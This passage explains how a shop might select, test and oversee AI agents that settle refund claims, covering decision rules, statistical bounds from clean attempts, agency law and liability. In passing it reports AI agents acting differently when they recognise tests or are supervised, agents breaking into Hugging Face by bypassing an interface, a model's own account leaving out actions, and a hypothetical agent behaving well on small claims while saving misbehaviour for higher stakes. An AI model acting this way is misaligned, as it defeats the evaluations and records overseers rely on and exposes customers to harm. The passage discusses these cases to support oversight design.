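The shop could instead set a minimum standard and take the cheapest agent that meets it. If the minimum is a 75% success rate, all three agents qualify and the shop would choose E, at $3 a claim.

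Or it could cap the rate of harmful events and choose the agent with the highest net value among those under the cap. With a cap of one harmful event in 1,000 claims (0.1%), only F qualifies.

Net value is a sensible guide when the shop bears all the losses itself and can survive them, because gains and losses average out over thousands of claims. But the shop has to put a price on everything, including a leak of customer records.

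A minimum standard is easier to apply, but it doesn't count performance above the minimum. D's extra 16 percentage points of success are worth $8 a claim and cost only $5 more. The rule also leaves out harm unless the standard covers it, and E is the most harmful of the three. A minimum standard suits work such as copying order numbers into a form, where a program can catch any error and little else can go wrong.

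The cap protects against rare disasters but lowers the shop's earnings. Before subtracting the cost of harm, D earns $40 a claim and F earns $26. F causes one fewer leak per 1,000 claims, so the shop gives up $14,000 for each leak it prevents. By choosing F, it treats a leak as costing at least that much. The cap limits the rate of leaks but not the total, so if the shop handled 10,000 claims a year, F would still leak records about five times.

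### When the best choice changes

The ranking depends on how much damage a harmful event does, and therefore on whether the damage is reversible. Reversibility is one of the task properties in DeepMind's delegation framework.

| Damage per event | Net value with D | Net value with E | Net value with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $38.50 | $35.00 | $25.50 |
| $10,000 | $25.00 | $17.00 | $21.00 |
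| $20,000 | $10.00 | −$3.00 | $16.00 |

If the wrong customer deletes the records unread, the damage may be only $1,000, and F's extra caution isn't worth its price. When an event costs more than $14,000, F is the best choice even without a cap. Reversible damage costs little only if someone notices it in time, so the shop should use the lower figure only for events that its checks would catch quickly.

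The choice also depends on what the shop would do without an agent. Suppose a clerk settles every claim correctly for $20 and never leaks records. The clerk's net value is $30, so when an event costs $10,000, the shop shouldn't use any of the agents. If overtime raises the clerk's cost to $30, the clerk's net value falls to $20, and D and F are both better. If nobody is free to answer the claims, even E is better than nothing on average.

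If the shop's human clerks leak records once in 500 claims, a 0.1% cap on leaks would rule them out too. A shop that applied the cap only to software could end up with more leaks than before.

### How many clean attempts does a cap require?

The shop doesn't know its agents' true harm rates and has to estimate them from a limited number of attempts. If the true rate is *h* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* attempts in a row without harm is (1 − *h*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates that is

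*h* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is where the earlier figure of about 810 clean attempts for a break-even rate of 0.37% comes from. To show that an agent is below the cap of 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000.

A good agent can easily fail this test. F's true rate of harmful events is half the cap, yet F has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without one. The shop could allow one event, but it would then need about 4,750 attempts to support the same bound, and F would still pass only 31% of the time. The shop would need a much longer test to approve F reliably.

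At $14 a claim, 3,000 attempts with F cost $42,000, although the claims F settles are useful work. A shop with 500 trade claims a year would need six years to make that many attempts. It will usually do better to limit the damage a single mistake can do, for example by letting the agent open only the records of the customer whose claim it is handling.

The bound also assumes that somebody would notice every harmful event. If the shop notices only half of them, 3,000 attempts with no observed harm support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

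### Why a clean record can mislead

The calculation applies to future claims only if they resemble the ones in the test. An agent with a perfect record on routine claims in spring may fail in December, when the shop has more claims, temporary staff and a new returns policy. People may also try to trick the agent once they learn that it can pay out money. Attempts are also not always independent. In the purchasing example from Darapaneni and colleagues, one misleading catalogue page caused 40 bad orders. An agent that didn't encounter such a page during testing could have a clean record and still be vulnerable to one.

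A model update can change how an agent behaves, even if the new model is better on average. If the shop has 3,000 clean attempts with the old model and 300 with the new one, the 300 alone support a bound on the failure rate no tighter than 1%. The older record is still some evidence if the update was small, but the shop can't calculate how much without knowing what changed. The shop should therefore ask its supplier for notice of updates and the option to keep the old version while it tests the new one.

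Some agents recognise tests, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the attempts it mistakes for real work show how it would behave in real work. If it recognised nine tests in ten, only 300 of 3,000 clean attempts would be useful evidence. The shop can't directly measure the share of tests an agent recognises, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Records from supervised real work avoid part of the problem, although an agent may also behave differently when it knows someone is supervising it.

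### What the law requires of a human agent

The agent makes some decisions about cost without the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss hands over a document at 3 p.m. that has to reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The boss says it's urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for an overnight courier, although two other services cost $100 and $75.

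Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150, in which case the boss has to bear the cost. The test is what a reasonable person in the assistant's position would have believed the boss wanted, not which service turned out to be the best value. A refund agent makes a similar judgement when it decides whether to spend $4 investigating a $5 claim. A principal that cares about such costs should give the agent a spending limit in advance.

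American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law. Under the rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, follow lawful instructions and stay within its actual authority. An agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to.

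Another rule, which Desai and Riedl quote, requires an agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. An agent with special skills has to meet a standard that fits those skills. These rules concern conduct as well as results, so a clerk who investigates a claim properly may have met the standard even if the decision is wrong, and a correct guess may fall short of it. Judging whether an agent was careful therefore requires looking at how it worked, not only at its success rate.

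Under the Restatement, a human agent must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know, and sometimes has to ask what an instruction means. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) examines how such duties might guide the design and regulation of AI agents. Kolt explains that an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. AI agents can create further agents mid-task, so the shop should decide beforehand whether its agent may do this.

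### Can software have these duties?

On the traditional view, stated in Kleinberger's law textbook (2011), a machine or computer program cannot be a legal agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. Besides the problem of consent, most of the remedies depend on an agent that can pay damages or fears losing its job.

Other scholars would change the law. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, describes a proposal to amend agency law so that it recognises computer programs as agents. Another proposal is for "Law-Following AIs", which would have legal duties without being legal persons and would refuse illegal orders even from their principals, as human agents already may. The proposal doesn't settle who pays when the software breaks the law anyway.

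Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, uses agency law as an analogy instead of applying it directly to software, but they disagree about how to use the analogy. Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents don't transfer well. Incentives may not influence software and wouldn't fix a lack of competence, and people can't closely monitor systems that work very fast. Kolt therefore proposes new legal and technical arrangements, including identifiers for AI agents, activity logs and more access for outside auditors.

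Desai and Riedl find these proposals too vague for engineers to use, and think existing software already solves more of the problem than Kolt acknowledges. An AI agent usually acts through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that another program accepts. It can't buy anything from an online shop unless the shop's system accepts the order. Software can also be programmed to report what it does, with little room to deviate, whereas a human agent can withhold information.

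Their argument is convincing for ordinary purchases, but less so for an agent that bypasses the interface, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The point about reporting also needs to distinguish the scaffold's record from the model's own account. A scaffold can record every tool call whatever the model does, but the model's account may leave things out, as it did in AISI's cybersecurity tests. If the shop wants the equivalent of a human agent's duty to inform, it should rely on the scaffold's record.

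The two articles also differ about loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents to respect the duty of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, since computer science has no equivalent rule. Kolt agrees that users need protection, but considers loyalty to one user alone too narrow, because an agent that serves its user perfectly may still harm everyone else. For example, an agent running an online business might buy products that badly damage the environment. Kolt leaves open how an agent should weigh different people's interests, which a developer would have to settle before building one.

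### Who should bear the cost of harm to others?

A shop that considers only its own costs can have good reason to choose an agent that harms its customers. Suppose each leak does customers $20,000 of damage, but they recover their losses in only one case in four because in the rest they never find out where the leak came from. The shop then pays $5,000 per leak on average, and its customers bear the other $15,000.

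| Per claim | D | F |
|---|---|---|
| Net value to the shop | $32.50 | $23.50 |
| Average loss left with customers | $22.50 | $7.50 |
| Net value counting both | $10.00 | $16.00 |

The shop gains $9 a claim by choosing D, while its customers lose $15. If the shop had to pay for all the damage, it would choose F without a cap. Liability can therefore correct the shop's choice, but only to the extent that victims can discover the harm, prove who caused it, and collect the money. Where they can't, regulators may need to set the cap.

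Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that a principal who benefits from working through an agent should also bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice. This would make the shop pay for leaks, since any business that gives software access to customer records can foresee them. Kolt questions whether foreseeability is a suitable limit on liability for AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. If principals were liable only for foreseeable harm, the victims of the strangest failures might get no compensation.

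Some rules would also create bad incentives. If liability depended on how closely a principal controlled its agent, a company could reduce its liability by supervising less. Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the refund case, that might be the shop if it gave the agent access to records it didn't need, or the developer if the model ignored a clear instruction. A victim may struggle to show which happened, so this approach depends on good logs.

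*Acting with AI* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on developers. It proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which a court would ask whether the developer had included specific safeguards, such as confirmation before important actions and records that nobody can secretly alter. Judges can check for these features without deciding whether a model's output was reasonable. But a system can have every required feature and still do harm. Confirmation, for example, offers little protection if the replies are automatic, as they were in AISI's simulations.

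The European Union has gone further by making producers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers defects in software, including those that arise because a system keeps learning after its release. If the claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes a defect. Member states have until December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive in 2025.

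Under the Restatement's rule about special skills, an AI agent built for medicine might face a higher liability standard than a general-purpose one doing the same work. Kolt warns that large developers might then leave specialised agents to smaller companies with less money for safety. A court could avoid this by basing the standard on the task instead of the product, so that any agent giving medical advice would have to meet the same standard.

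Third parties can also lose by relying on what an agent says. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount, which the airline later refused to give him. Desai and Riedl recount that the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its agents said, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument.

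According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals typically defend themselves by arguing that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. The second defence often fails when the principal's own conduct made the agent appear authorised, which the Restatement calls apparent authority. If courts applied the same rule to software, a shop that put a refund agent on its website might have to honour a promise that its private instructions prohibited. Desai and Riedl explain that the rule exists for human agents because a principal could otherwise keep the profitable deals its agents made and disown the rest.

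### Extending authority in steps

A shop doesn't have to give an agent full authority on the first day. It can start with small refunds and raise the limit as the agent's record grows. Suppose the shop will accept an expected loss of no more than *b* per claim. After *n* clean claims, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3/*n*, so the most it should let a single mistake cost is

*L* = *bn*/3.

If *b* is $1, the limits are as follows.

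| Clean claims so far | Largest loss to allow from one mistake |
|---|---|
| 60 | $20 |
| 600 | $200 |
| 3,000 | $1,000 |

This lets the agent do useful work while the shop collects evidence, and early mistakes do little damage. Keeping an agent at a low level permanently would also be expensive, as it was in Su's simulation.

The formula assumes that the harm rate is the same for small and large claims, but it may differ. Large claims are often longer and more complicated, and agents usually succeed less often at longer tasks of the same kind. A higher level of authority also brings new tools, and if an agent has never been able to delete records, its past performance can't show whether it would delete one by mistake. Fraudsters have more reason to attack an agent that can pay out $1,000 than one that can pay out $20. An agent with aims of its own might also behave well on small claims and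 misbehave only when it has more to gain.

For these reasons, a clean record on small claims is better evidence that the agent is ready for a trial with larger ones than that it can safely handle them alone. During the trial, the agent could propose settlements while a person approved each payment. This would give the shop evidence about how the agent handles large claims without giving it control of the money. The shop should restart the count at each level. Large claims are rarer, so the evidence would accumulate slowly, and each approval would add to the cost of checking.

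The shop should also be ready to reduce an agent's authority after a harmful event or a major update. Under the Restatement rule that Kolt quotes, a principal can be liable for negligence in retaining an agent, so a shop that keeps a faulty agent after a warning could face a stronger claim.

Changing the software's permissions may not be enough. Under the American Law Institute's rules, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and ends only when outsiders can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission. If a supplier has accepted orders from the shop's agent for a year, the shop should also tell the supplier when it withdraws the agent's authority to buy.
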